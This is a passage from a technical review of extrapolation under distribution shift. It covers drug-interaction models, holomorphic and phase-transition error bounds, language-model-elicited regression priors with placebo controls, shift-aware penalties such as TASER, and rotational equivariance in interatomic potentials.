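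The functions $f_j$ are the separate effects of single factors. Each $g_k$ is an interaction that acts on a weighted sum of at least two factors, and $h_k$ sets how the shared noise $\varepsilon$ enters it. Šola and colleagues fit the model with the same loss as engression. Their main theorem assumes that each $g_k$ is built from exponentials and polynomials but is not itself a polynomial, and that the interactions together increase with $\varepsilon$. It also assumes that each $h_k$ is unbounded and that different interactions involve different sets of factors. If two such models give the same distribution of responses along every single-factor axis, they also give the same distribution for every combination within the single-factor ranges. For example, if each drug was tested up to 10 units, the guarantee covers any mixture with at most 10 units of each. Outside those ranges, the data still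 determine the interaction part up to a constant, but not the separate effects $f_j$.

There is a further condition, that the functions $h_k$ grow at different rates, and four factors are enough to show why some such condition is needed. Consider

$$2^{x_1+x_2+\varepsilon} + 2^{x_3+x_4+\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{x_1+x_3+\varepsilon} + 2^{x_2+x_4+\varepsilon}.$$

If only one factor is nonzero, the two formulas always agree, including in their noise. With $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the others at zero, they give $5 \cdot 2^\varepsilon$ and $4 \cdot 2^\varepsilon$. No amount of single-factor data can determine which pairs interact here, because the noise enters both interactions in the same way. A pharmacologist would probably have no way to know that it enters them differently.

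Šola and colleagues nearly always use one interaction term, which avoids this problem but limits what the model can represent. Their networks also do not enforce all the theorem's conditions. The table gives squared errors on drug combinations after training on single drugs, scaled so that 1 equals the variance of the single-drug responses.

| Data | DExtrI | Additive network | Engression | Ordinary network | Linear model |
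|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil (38 drugs) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| ALMANAC (101 drugs) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

DExtrI was clearly best on the first collection, though its error was as large as the variance of the single-drug responses. On the second, the additive network did better, so assuming no interactions was the more useful bias. DExtrI also had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks that involved training on about 40 trials, which varied one setting of a small neural network at a time, and then predicting how well the network performs when five of its settings change together.

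### Very smooth functions of many variables

A function is holomorphic if it still has a derivative when its inputs are complex numbers. This is a much stronger form of smoothness than having no kinks. The values of a holomorphic function on any short interval determine it throughout the connected region where it is holomorphic, so $f$ and $f + r\max(0, x-b)$ cannot both be holomorphic. But the sine and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial are both holomorphic everywhere, so we can only tell them apart by their tiny differences in the data window.

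Extrapolating a holomorphic function is possible in principle but very sensitive to noise. Let the training range run from −1 to 1 and the test range from $-\omega$ to $\omega$, and define $\zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2-1}$. Suppose the function is holomorphic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane that crosses the real axis at $\pm(\rho + 1/\rho)/2$. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, recall that a polynomial of degree $n$ can then approximate it on the test range with an error of order $n(\zeta(\omega)/\rho)^n$. However, such a polynomial can amplify errors in the fit by up to about $n\,\zeta(\omega)^n$. With $\omega = 1.25$ and $\rho = 4$, $\zeta(\omega)$ is 2, so the approximation error is of order $n\,2^{-n}$ and errors in the fit can grow by a factor of up to about $n\,2^n$.

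| Degree | Approximation error | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 21 million |

To limit the amplification, the analyst has to raise the degree very slowly as the sample grows. The error then falls only as a power of the sample size, rather than exponentially.

With very many variables, the error falls only as a power of the sample size, even inside the training range. Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation to a somewhat larger box can keep the same power, which they call a "blessing of high dimensionality". High-dimensional problems are still no easier than one-dimensional ones. Requiring stability slows convergence less in high dimensions because the exponential rate was never available there.

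Their assumption gives each variable $i$ a number $b_i$, which is small if the function is very smooth in that variable. The function must be holomorphic, and no larger than 1, in every product of ellipses that extend $s_i$ beyond the training range with $\sum_i b_i s_i \le \epsilon$. The total $\epsilon$ is a budget of smoothness shared among the variables. If the test box has half-width $\omega$ in every variable and the $b_i$ fall off fast enough, the worst error anywhere in the box is, with high probability, at most of order

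$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p} + \frac{\|e\|_2}{\log^2 m}, \qquad\text{provided}\qquad \zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1} < 1 + \frac{\epsilon}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of random training points, $\|e\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared measurement errors, and $p$ is between 0 and 1. A smaller $p$ gives a faster rate but a shorter reach. For $\epsilon/\sum_i b_i = 7$, the condition is as follows.

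| $p$ | Error, ignoring logarithms and noise | Largest half-width $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $m^{-1}$ | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | $m^{-1/2}$ | 1.59 |
| 4/5 | $m^{-1/4}$ | 2.13 |

A budget of 7 means the function stays smooth and bounded in ellipses that reach 8 times the training half-width in every variable at once, but the guarantee with the $m^{-1}$ rate covers a box only 25% wider than the training range.

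The box can be much wider in some variables than in others. If $b_i$ is proportional to $i^{-5}$, with a small enough constant, the $i$-th variable can range $i$ times as far as in training, and the error still falls at a rate close to $m^{-1}$, compared with about $m^{-4}$ inside the training range. However, a function that stays bounded over such a huge region in one variable has to be nearly flat in it, which makes the wider range less impressive.

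Choosing the polynomials requires knowing the test box, but not how the test cases are distributed within it or the values of $b_i$ and $\epsilon$. The box matters because polynomials grow quickly. A standard degree-ten Legendre polynomial never exceeds 1 in size between −1 and 1, but it reaches about 20 at 1.1, 210 at 1.25 and 96,000 at 2. A term that is safe in a box extending to 1.1 could therefore ruin predictions in one extending to 2. An analyst who trains for one box and later uses the model in a larger one has no guarantee.

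More data may not remove the error caused by noise. If every measurement can be off by up to $\chi$, the total noise $\|e\|_2$ can grow like $\sqrt{m}\,\chi$, so the bound eventually gets worse as $m$ increases. Balancing the bound's two terms at $p = 1/2$ gives a best guaranteed error of order $\chi^{2/3}$, or about $10^{-4}$ for measurements accurate to $10^{-6}$. This guarantee covers the worst possible pattern of errors, and independent noise would probably do less harm.

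The estimator is also impractical, because it would have to fit a vast collection of polynomial spaces and keep the best. Adcock and colleagues prove similar bounds for neural networks, but only for networks built by hand to imitate those polynomials. They also tested more ordinary networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow, and the error outside the training distribution again fell as a power of the sample size. The theorems don't cover these networks, though they make the result less surprising.

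### Error bounds across a phase transition

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, test a stronger assumption on a problem that looks harder. A magnet loses its magnetisation above a critical temperature $T_c$, and they ask whether a model trained only on data from above $T_c$ can predict what happens below it.

The magnetisation has a kink at the critical temperature $T_c$, but the free energy that determines it is smooth. In a standard theory the free energy is roughly $a(T)m^2 + b(T)m^4$, where $m$ is the magnetisation, and the magnet settles where this is lowest. Above $T_c$ the coefficient $a(T)$ is positive and the minimum is at $m = 0$, while below $T_c$ it is negative and there are two minima, one on either side of zero. Since $a(T)$ passes smoothly through zero, a model that continues its trend can predict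 the new phase. Choosing to model the free energy instead of the magnetisation therefore builds in a good deal of prior knowledge about the physics.

Wei and colleagues measure extrapolation by the ratio of the mean squared error in the new region $Q$ to that in the training region $P$. Assume that the error function, the truth minus the fit, is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x)$ of known features, such as all powers up to degree $d$. Its mean square is then $w^\top A w$ in $Q$ and $w^\top B w$ in $P$, where $A$ and $B$ are the averages of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the two regions. The largest possible ratio is the largest $\lambda$ for which $Av = \lambda Bv$ has a nonzero solution $v$, so

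$$\text{MSE}_Q \le \lambda_{\max}(A,B)\;\text{MSE}_P.$$

This bound requires no measurements in $Q$. For linear regression, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose trace appears in Ge and colleagues' bound. With one input and training data spread evenly between −1 and 1, the result is as follows.

| Form of the error function | $Q$ from 2 to 4 | $Q$ from 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
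| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | 29 | 110 |
| Quadratic | 1,075 | 15,230 |

Doubling the distance from the centre of the data multiplies the bound by about 4 for lines and 14 for quadratics. Far from the data, the bound for a polynomial of degree $d$ grows roughly as the distance to the power $2d$, so the factor for each doubling approaches $2^{2d}$.

Noise affects the bound only through the error in the training region, and the paper gives no separate law for its effect. In the quadratic example, 300 measurements with noise of 0.1 give a mean squared error of about 0.0001 inside the training range. With that error, the bound is about 0.11 on the nearer region and 1.5 on the farther one. Halving the noise divides the training-range error and both bounds by four.

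Older bounds for polynomials use only the volumes of the regions. One that the paper takes from earlier work is

$$\text{MSE}_Q \le (2d)^{2d}\,\rho_Q\,\rho_P^{2d}\;\text{MSE}_P,$$

where $\rho_P$ and $\rho_Q$ are the volume of the smallest rectangle containing both regions divided by the volume of each. For degree 8 and two adjacent regions of equal size, the factor is about $2 \times 10^{24}$, which is useless in practice.

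Kernel regression predicts from similarities between inputs, and its full version has infinitely many features, so no finite bound exists. Wei and colleagues approximate it with $M$ random cosine waves. For $k$ distinct frequencies in one dimension, where $k$ is at most $2M$, they prove that the ratio cannot exceed either of two limits:

$$\Big(C\,\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}\Big)^{2k-2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\nu}{\mu}.$$

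Here $\ell$ is the length of the shortest interval containing both regions, $\ell_0$ is the length of the training interval, and $C$ is a constant. For these waves, $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix corresponding to $A$, and $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix corresponding to $B$. Neither $\nu$ nor $\mu$ depends on the distance between the regions, so the error cannot grow forever, as we would expect because waves, unlike polynomials, are bounded. But with 2,000 waves the exponent can be almost 8,000, so the power-law part is little help in estimating any real error.

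The experiments covered five systems. The table gives the squared error in the unseen phase as a percentage of the variance there.

| System | Polynomial | Random waves | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Liquid mixture | 0.14 | 0.08 | under 0.01 | 32 |
| Electron in a vibrating lattice | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 30 |
| Superconductor (laboratory data) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.83 | 11 |
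| Fluid heated from below | 3.2 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

In the last system, the unseen phase is a motionless fluid whose temperature profile doesn't depend on the strength of heating. The network's predictions level off outside its training data, and here that happened to be almost right. The network was still much worse at locating the transition, with an error of 10.8% compared with 2% to 5% for the other methods.

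A network given the formula $a(T)m^2 + b(T)m^4 + c(T)$ and left to learn only the three coefficients also failed on the magnet. Its $a(T)$ never became negative, because the training data contained only positive values and nothing made the network continue the trend. The correct formula helped little without an assumption about how its coefficients change with temperature.

The computed bound held in all five systems, and the measured error ratio grew roughly as a power of the distance, though for random waves it levelled off in some cases. But the guarantee requires the error function to be an exact combination of the features. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that four of the systems don't meet this condition, but write that the magnet does. The magnet appears to fail it too, because their formula for its free energy contains $1/T$ and $1/T^3$, which no polynomial in $T$ and $m$ can match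 exactly. The results are therefore encouraging empirical evidence for the bound, but the theorem does not appear to guarantee it in any of the five systems.

### Which of these assumptions can the data test?

These assumptions can't all be ranked by strength. Assuming a polynomial of fixed degree is stronger than assuming a holomorphic function, because polynomials are holomorphic everywhere. Engression allows any smooth increasing curve, a far larger class than the polynomials, but it adds a strict assumption about the noise. In each case, the training data can reveal some violations but not others.

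| Assumption | Violation the data can expose | Violation they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways noise and an increasing curve | Percentile curves are not sideways copies of one another | The effect of the input changes just past the edge |
| Interactions through weighted sums | Spread changes along an axis in a way the model cannot fit | Different pairs interact but share the same noise |
| Holomorphy with a known budget | The function varies too quickly for the budget | A weak singularity lies just outside the range |
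| Fixed set of features | The best fit is poor inside the range | A missing feature is negligible inside the range |

Engression's noise assumption has the most informative check. If noise is added to the input, the 90th-percentile curve must be the median curve moved to the left, whereas noise added to the output would move it up. The check can distinguish the two unless the curve is a straight line. Passing it supports the noise assumption inside the range of the data, but doesn't guarantee correct predictions outside it. For example, if a safety valve held the input at 4.2 whenever someone set it higher, the data up to 4 would look exactly the same, but the prediction of 23.04 at $x = 4.8$ would be wrong.

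Holomorphy is much harder to check. Adding $0.001/(1.3-x)^2$ to a function changes it by at most 0.011 between −1 and 1, and noise of 0.1 would easily hide that change in a small sample. At $x = 1.25$, the same term changes the function by 0.4. The new function is still holomorphic on the whole test range, and it violates the assumption only because its singularity at 1.3 is too close for the assumed budget. In practice the budget has to come from theory, and mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations are smooth enough.

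For drug combinations, a laboratory can test the assumption directly by measuring a few mixtures. Measurements from the target region can also check extrapolation across a phase transition, where they are possible, but a handful can be misleading. For the magnet, Wei and colleagues found that error estimates based on 20 random points in the new phase were, more often than not, less than half the true error. The largest errors were presumably concentrated in a small part of the region, which a small sample can easily miss.

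## Do penalties built from expert knowledge improve predictions on new populations?

The theorems on extrapolation require assumptions from outside the data, such as a physical formula or a known form for the noise. An analyst who predicts house prices or cancer deaths rarely has either, but specialists may know roughly which factors matter and in which direction. A Gaussian penalty can pull coefficients towards values based on this knowledge, whereas ridge regression pulls them towards zero. Langseth and colleagues tested whether this improves predictions for a new population, using language models in place of specialists.

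### Asking people and asking language models

Informative priors traditionally come from human experts. Langseth and colleagues, citing the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, describe eliciting these priors as demanding and slow. Few experts are statisticians, so an interviewer has to guide them through questions about probabilities and effect sizes, and the result may still be a poor prior.

Language models can answer the same questions repeatedly at little cost, but they make mistakes too. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, models usually got the direction of an effect right, but their stated uncertainty was too small for some variables and too large for others. Langseth and colleagues therefore asked for the coefficients many times and measured how much the answers varied, instead of asking for uncertainty directly.

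Each prompt gave the model a role, such as epidemiologist, described the features and the training population, and asked for one plausible set of coefficients. It included hints from the researchers, for example that glucose is the strongest single predictor of diabetes, but never mentioned the new population. The researchers used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each with and without a reasoning step, and collected 50 answers from each of the twelve variants.

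If $\beta^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th answer and $M = 50$, the mean and covariance of the answers are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \beta^{(m)}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m \big(\beta^{(m)}-\hat\mu\big)\big(\beta^{(m)}-\hat\mu\big)^\top.$$

The mean of the answers for each coefficient becomes the penalty's target. The simplest version ignores the spread of the answers, while another divides each coefficient's penalty by their variance. If the answers for glucose have a variance of 0.01 and those for body mass index have a variance of 0.09, the same departure from the target is penalised nine times as heavily for glucose. The most detailed version uses the whole covariance matrix.

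Cross-validation on the training population then picks the overall strength $\lambda$ from 51 candidates.

Sometimes a model gave the same number all 50 times, as one did for four of the eleven housing features. The variance is then zero and its inverse is infinite, so the researchers added $10^{-8}$ to every variance. That still multiplies the penalty by a hundred million, which in effect fixes the coefficient. A standard method for stabilising covariance matrices gave almost the same gain on the housing data, 11.10% instead of 11.15%, so the result there did not depend on this detail.

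### Results on five datasets

Each dataset divides naturally into populations by a variable that the models were not given. The table gives the average reduction in error on the new population, compared with a penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero. Error is mean squared error for housing and cancer deaths, and log loss for the other three datasets, which have yes-or-no outcomes. Log loss is larger when a wrong prediction is more confident.

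| Dataset | Training population → new population | Training cases | Target only | With variances | With full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Newer → older housing | 284 | −0.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Cancer deaths by county | US South → other regions | 1,106 | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland → Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 12.2% | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| Diabetes | Age 29 or under → over 29 | 316 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
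| Adult (census income) | Private → non-private employment | 27,124 | 0.0% | −0.05% | −0.04% |

The elicited priors helped on four of the five datasets. On the housing data, the target did not help without the variances, so the gain came from the models' relative confidence in different coefficients. On the cancer data, adding the variances made predictions worse. The coefficients that the answers agreed on most were not the ones that transferred best.

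The housing result also depends on which features the model includes. When the researchers removed a feature based on the share of Black residents, the best average gain fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Major software libraries had withdrawn the dataset because of that feature.

To measure uncertainty, they redrew the training sample up to 50 times, retuned $\lambda$ each time, and resampled the test cases. There are 24 results, counting both log loss and a ranking score for the yes-or-no outcomes. In ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain lies entirely above zero. The range is wider for an analyst who fits the model only once. For the housing model with full covariance, the confidence interval for the average gain runs from 1.2% to 14.5%, while the predicted range for a single run is −0.6% to 18.9%.

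For heart disease, the priors improved the predicted probabilities but barely changed how the model ranked patients by risk. The F1 score, a common measure of classifiers, made the benefit look larger than it was. This score depends on a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5, above which the model predicts "yes". Diabetes affected 21% of the younger patients and almost 50% of the older ones, so a cut-off of 0.5 was too high, and the prior happened to push more patients over it, which raised the F1 score by 0.089. When the cut-off was instead chosen for each model using the training data, the ordinary model's F1 score rose by 0.166 and the prior's advantage disappeared.

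### Placebo priors

Grosse's simulation raised the possibility that a penalty only stabilises the fit, in which case even a wrong target might work. Langseth and colleagues tested this with placebo priors, which corrupt the elicited target but preserve its overall size. One kind reassigns the elicited numbers to randomly chosen features, so the coefficient meant for glucose might end up on blood pressure. The other randomly flips signs. The researchers retuned $\lambda$ for every placebo.

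The 24 comparisons covered four datasets, three versions of the penalty and two kinds of placebo, and each used 100 or 200 random placebos. They excluded the Adult dataset because its priors had no effect to explain. The real prior significantly outperformed the placebos in 20 comparisons, 10 for each kind of placebo. On the housing data, at most two of 200 placebos did as well as the real prior. On both the housing and cancer data, a typical placebo did worse than pulling the coefficients toward zero.

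These results show that the benefit depended on attaching the right effects to the right features, as we would expect if the penalty contains knowledge. They rule out the explanation that any nonzero target of about the right size would have worked.

The placebos cannot show where that knowledge came from. The researchers' hints gave the signs of the most important coefficients, so some of the knowledge came from them. The datasets are also public, and most are old and widely used, so a model that gives the same coefficient 50 times may be reproducing a published analysis. A prior with the hinted signs and equal magnitudes would have been a useful extra control. If it had performed as well as the language models' priors, the models would have added little.

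### Better regularisation or better transfer?

A prior that improves predictions for a new population may improve them for the old one too. Langseth and colleagues checked this by scoring the same models on held-out cases from the training population. The figures below, from a single split of the data, are reductions in squared error for housing and cancer and improvements in the ranking score for the other two.

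| Dataset | Gain on the training population | Gain on the new population |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Heart disease | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Diabetes | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Cancer deaths | 0.1% | 3.9% |

On the first three datasets, the prior helped at least as much without a shift as with one. Langseth and colleagues conclude that shrinking the coefficients towards the prior was just better regularisation than shrinking them towards zero. These datasets have only about 240 to 320 training cases, so the coefficient estimates are noisy, and shrinking them towards a sensible target improves them for any population. This improvement is useful, but it isn't evidence that the prior corrected for the shift.

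Only the cancer data fit the stronger claim. With 1,106 counties and 13 features, the model already predicted well within the South, and the prior barely improved its predictions there. The prior did reduce error outside the South, as would be expected if it had corrected relationships specific to southern counties.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The 3.9% comes from a favourable split, and the average over 50 splits was 2.4%. The 0.1% comes from one held-out fifth of the southern data, roughly 280 counties. The result also covers only one new population, so it may not hold for a different division of the country.

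### Why a large dataset can silence the prior

On the Adult data, which had over 27,000 training cases, the prior had no practical effect. The prior may have contained nothing useful, or the method for choosing $\lambda$ may have been unable to detect its usefulness.

In the earlier example with one slope, the penalised estimate was an average of the least-squares slope and the target, with weights $S$ (the sum of the squared inputs) and $\lambda$. As the data accumulate, $S$ grows, so a prior of fixed strength loses its influence. A larger $\lambda$ could compensate, but cross-validation chooses $\lambda$ to minimise error on the training population. With unlimited data, the least-squares slope minimises that error, so cross-validation will choose a $\lambda$ near zero, even if the target is exactly right for the new population.

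More data from the old population therefore give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope and lead the tuning procedure to discard the information that could correct it. On the cancer data, the prior made almost no difference to performance on the training population, which is presumably why the tuning procedure kept it.

If the analyst has the inputs but not the outcomes for the new population, they can give more weight in cross-validation to training cases that resemble that population. This has the same limits as reweighting the fit itself.

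The penalty strength $\lambda$ can be hard to tune on very small datasets. The researchers also ran an experiment on ruminant digestion with 124 training cases, where the cross-validation score hardly changed with $\lambda$. Cross-validation selected a value near zero, and the models did no better than an unpenalised fit.

### Avoiding bad priors without finding the best

The twelve variants and four ways of using the answers (the fourth blends the predictions of two models) give 48 candidate priors for each dataset. Their effects ranged from a 2.3% increase in error to an 11.2% reduction on the housing data, and from a 2.9% increase to a 6.1% reduction on the cancer data. On every dataset, at least one candidate was worse than a zero target, so a study with a single language model and a single prompt could have found that the prior reduced error or that it increased it.

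Choosing the candidate with the best cross-validation score gave reductions of 2.7% for housing and 2.1% for cancer, well short of the best available. The top candidates' scores were too close to tell apart, and on three of the five datasets the best two differed by only 0.06 standard errors. But the procedure always avoided the worst candidates, and Langseth and colleagues describe its benefit as safety rather than optimality.

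The headline 7.9% gain on the housing data came from the full-covariance penalty, which an analyst relying on cross-validation alone would not have chosen. The top-scoring candidate was a target-only prior, whose average gain over repeated splits was about zero.

Averaging the answers can also be risky. One model gave sensible values for the effect of property tax in 49 of its 50 answers, but the other implied that raising the tax rate by one unit would lower a home's value by \$50,000. That answer moved the average far from the rest, and using the median would have largely avoided the problem.

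### AutoElicit and LoID

AutoElicit, a 2025 method, prompts a language model for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient. It repeats the request with 100 rewordings of the task and combines the answers into one prior.

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, avoid generated answers altogether. Their method, LoID, gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of smoking on cancer recurrence is" and reads off the probabilities $P^+$ and $P^-$ that the next word is "positive" or "negative". The score for that sentence is

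$$\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The average score over many wordings becomes the prior mean of the coefficient, and the standard deviation of the scores becomes its uncertainty. The same model always produces the same prior, without the randomness of sampling.

A possible weakness is that the score measures how strongly the model favours one direction, not how large the effect is. A tiny effect whose direction everybody agrees on could get a large coefficient, so LoID may depend more than the other methods on data to correct the size.

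| | AutoElicit | LoID | Langseth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Stated best guesses | Preference for "positive" over "negative" | Average of 50 sampled answers |
| Source of the uncertainty | Stated standard deviations and 100 rewordings | Variation between wordings | Variation between answers to one prompt |
| Strength of the prior | Set by the elicited numbers | Set by the elicited numbers | Tuned by cross-validation |

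Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested LoID on 15 datasets. They removed part of each training population, such as a range of ages, then tested the model on a random sample of the whole population. LoID improved on the ordinary model on 13 of them. On average, it recovered 42% of the accuracy lost by training on the restricted sample instead of a representative one. According to Langseth and colleagues, it also outperformed AutoElicit on 11 of 15 datasets.

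These results call for some caution because the team used four of the 15 datasets to choose the language model and the number of wordings. The test populations also included people like those in the training data, so the shift was milder than moving from Cleveland to Hungary. However, one dataset consisted of private hospital records of 508 patients with head and neck cancer, which no language model could have memorised. AutoElicit's evaluation involved no shift, and Langseth and colleagues ran neither method on their data, so we don't know which of the three transfers best.

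### Penalising the directions in which inputs will move

Sometimes the analyst knows little about the coefficients but knows how the inputs will change. For example, if a new hospital stains its tissue slides differently, the model should ignore variation in stain.

In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput (2026) asks when a penalty can achieve this. Suppose an input changes by $\Delta$ between training and use, but the correct answer always stays the same. The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$ describes the directions in which inputs move and how far. For a linear model $w^\top x$, the penalty is $\lambda w^\top\Sigma' w$, where the analyst chooses $\Sigma'$. This is the general Gaussian penalty with a target of zero. For a neural network, the corresponding penalty applies to the derivatives of its internal representation with respect to the input.

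In the linear case, we can see why this might work by calculating the error after the shift. If $\Delta$ has mean zero and is independent of everything else,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w^\top(x+\Delta))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-w^\top x)^2\big] + w^\top\Sigma_{\text{task}}w.$$

The last term, which Rajput calls drift, equals the penalty when $\Sigma' = \Sigma_{\text{task}}$ and $\lambda = 1$. An analyst who knows $\Sigma_{\text{task}}$ can therefore minimise the error in the new conditions using only training data.

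Rajput's main theorem covers the case where $\Sigma'$ is wrong. In his simplified model, the penalty multiplies the weight along each principal direction of $\Sigma'$ by $1/(1+2\lambda s)$, where $s$ is the size of $\Sigma'$ in that direction. As $\lambda$ grows, this factor goes to zero if $s$ is positive but stays at 1 if $s$ is zero. The drift is therefore certain to vanish only if $\Sigma'$ penalises every direction in which the inputs move. If $\Sigma'$ misses one, that direction lies in the penalty's null space, and no value of $\lambda$ can remove the drift along it.

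When the directions are unknown, Rajput recommends penalising all of them equally so that none is missed. In the linear model, this always gives less drift than no penalty, but less drift does not always mean less error. For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1, their true coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8, and the first input picks up noise with variance 4 in the new conditions. The table gives the drift and the error in excess of the unavoidable noise.

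| Direction penalised | Drift, very strong penalty | Excess error, very strong penalty | Excess error, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| First input (correct) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Both equally | 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Second input (wrong) | 1.44 | 2.08 | 1.44 (no penalty) |

The equal penalty is a reasonable default here if its strength is right. A very strong penalty eliminates drift by keeping the model from using either input, including the one that still works. Rajput acknowledges that too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy.

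Rajput's clearest test used small pictures of clothing, with heavy noise added along 16 known directions. Removing the model's sensitivity to those directions gave an accuracy of 75.8% on the noisy pictures, compared with 65.5% for treating all directions equally, 44.1% for removing the wrong ones and 39.9% for doing nothing. This ordering matches the theory. However, the method removed the directions outright and relied on knowledge that an analyst wouldn't normally have. Rajput reports that penalties applied during training at practical strengths may fail to separate the right directions from the wrong ones.

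He also compared penalised and unpenalised models in seven fields, including speech recognition and medical imaging, and the penalised model did better on all 15 main measures. The type of penalty varied, and only three of the 15 measures involved the equal penalty. In speech recognition, the word error rate fell from 23.3% to 14.6% with the penalty, but a further run of ordinary training reached 13.9%, so the penalty probably did not cause the improvement. Other robustness methods did better than the penalised model in some direct comparisons.

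### TASER and the sine wave

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, take the directions from the training data instead of from an analyst. If $p(x)$ is the density of the training inputs, their penalty is the average over those inputs of

$$\big(\Delta f(x) + \nabla\log p(x)^\top\nabla f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\Delta f$ is now the sum of the second derivatives of the model's output $f$. The vector $\nabla\log p(x)$ points in the direction in which the training inputs become more common most quickly. The penalty therefore discourages the model from responding to changes that would move an input away from familiar territory, and the $\Delta f$ term discourages sharp bends.

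In a simulation with 80 inputs, the data lay close to a sphere in the first 40 inputs, and the other 40 were nearly zero. A simpler version of the penalty, without the $\Delta f$ term, cut the network's sensitivity to movements away from the sphere from 0.83 to 0.05, while its sensitivity along the sphere stayed at about 6. The penalty is based on the assumption that directions in which the training inputs barely vary are unimportant. That assumption would be wrong for problems like those of Kim and Oh, where the useful signal lies along such directions.

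Kozyra and Reinert tested extrapolation on $y = \sin x$ with no noise. They drew the training inputs from a standard Gaussian, so 95% of them lay between about −2 and 2, and spread the test points evenly from −10 to 10. The table gives the mean squared error on the test points.

| Penalty strength | Weight decay | TASER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.0001 | 5.34 | 1.23 |
| 0.001 | 5.41 | 1.25 |
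| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 2.55 | 0.54 |

TASER had lower error than weight decay at three of the four penalty strengths, and its results varied much less. At a strength of 0.01, it did worse than both weight decay and no penalty. At the two lowest strengths, it was only slightly better than no penalty. Only one network was trained per setting, so differences this small could be due to chance.

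A model that predicted zero everywhere would have had an error of 0.48, lower than every figure in the table, including those at 0.1, where the improvement looks substantial. TASER made the extrapolation more stable, but it still did not resemble a sine wave.

The form of the penalty explains why. Kozyra and Reinert show that for Gaussian inputs and well-behaved functions, the penalty equals the average of $f''(x)^2 + f'(x)^2$ over the training distribution. For the sine, this average is 1, because $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x = 1$. Only a constant function has a penalty of zero, so TASER penalises the true function more than a flat one. The penalty also has very little direct influence far from the training data. Half of the test points were above 5 or below −5, but we would expect only about one of the roughly 1.3 million random training inputs to fall there.

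Kozyra and Reinert also prove a bound on how much the model's average output can change in a new population. For standard Gaussian training inputs, the change is at most $\rho\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the penalty without its strength factor and $\rho$ measures how different the two populations are. If the inputs keep the same spread but their mean moves from 0 to 3, $\rho$ is about 90. For the evenly spread test points in the sine experiment, $\rho$ is about 2.6 billion, so the bound is not useful there.

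## Do built-in symmetries and physical laws improve extrapolation?

Some prior knowledge is much firmer than a language model's guess about a coefficient. Rotating a molecule in empty space does not change its energy, and heat spreads along a metal rod according to a known differential equation. An analyst can build such facts into a model exactly or penalise departures from them. Either approach improves extrapolation only in the directions that the facts describe. A model that handles every rotation correctly can still fail on a molecule whose bonds are longer than any in its training data.

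### What equivariance guarantees

Much of the recent evidence on symmetry comes from interatomic potentials. These models take the types and positions of the atoms in a molecule or crystal and predict its energy and the force on each atom. Chemists train them on quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow.

Let $X$ be the atomic positions and $R$ a rotation. The true energy $E$ and forces $F$ satisfy

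$$E(RX) = E(X), \qquad F(RX) = R\,F(X).$$

The energy stays the same, which makes it invariant, and the force arrows turn with the molecule. A function whose output turns with its input in this way is equivariant. If a model $f$ of the forces is also equivariant, then

$$|f(RX) - F(RX)| = |R f(X) - R F(X)| = |f(X) - F(X)|,$$

because a rotation does not change lengths. The model's error on a molecule is therefore the same in every orientation, even if the training data contained only one.

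The energy of a two-atom molecule, with one atom at the origin and the other at $(x, y)$, depends only on the distance $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. Suppose every training molecule lies along the $x$-axis, with $r$ between 1 and 2. An unconstrained model could add any multiple of $y$ to its prediction without affecting the fit, because $y$ is always zero in the data. A model that receives only $r$ cannot do this. For that model, predicting the energy of a tilted molecule with $r = 1.5$ is interpolation, much as sine and cosine features brought distant points back among the training points. At $r = 3$ both models have to extrapolate, and the symmetry gives no information about how energy changes with distance.

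Augmenting the training data with rotated copies, with the forces rotated to match, makes a model only approximately symmetric. The copies cover a finite number of orientations, and the model has to interpolate between them.

### Symmetries learned from transformed copies

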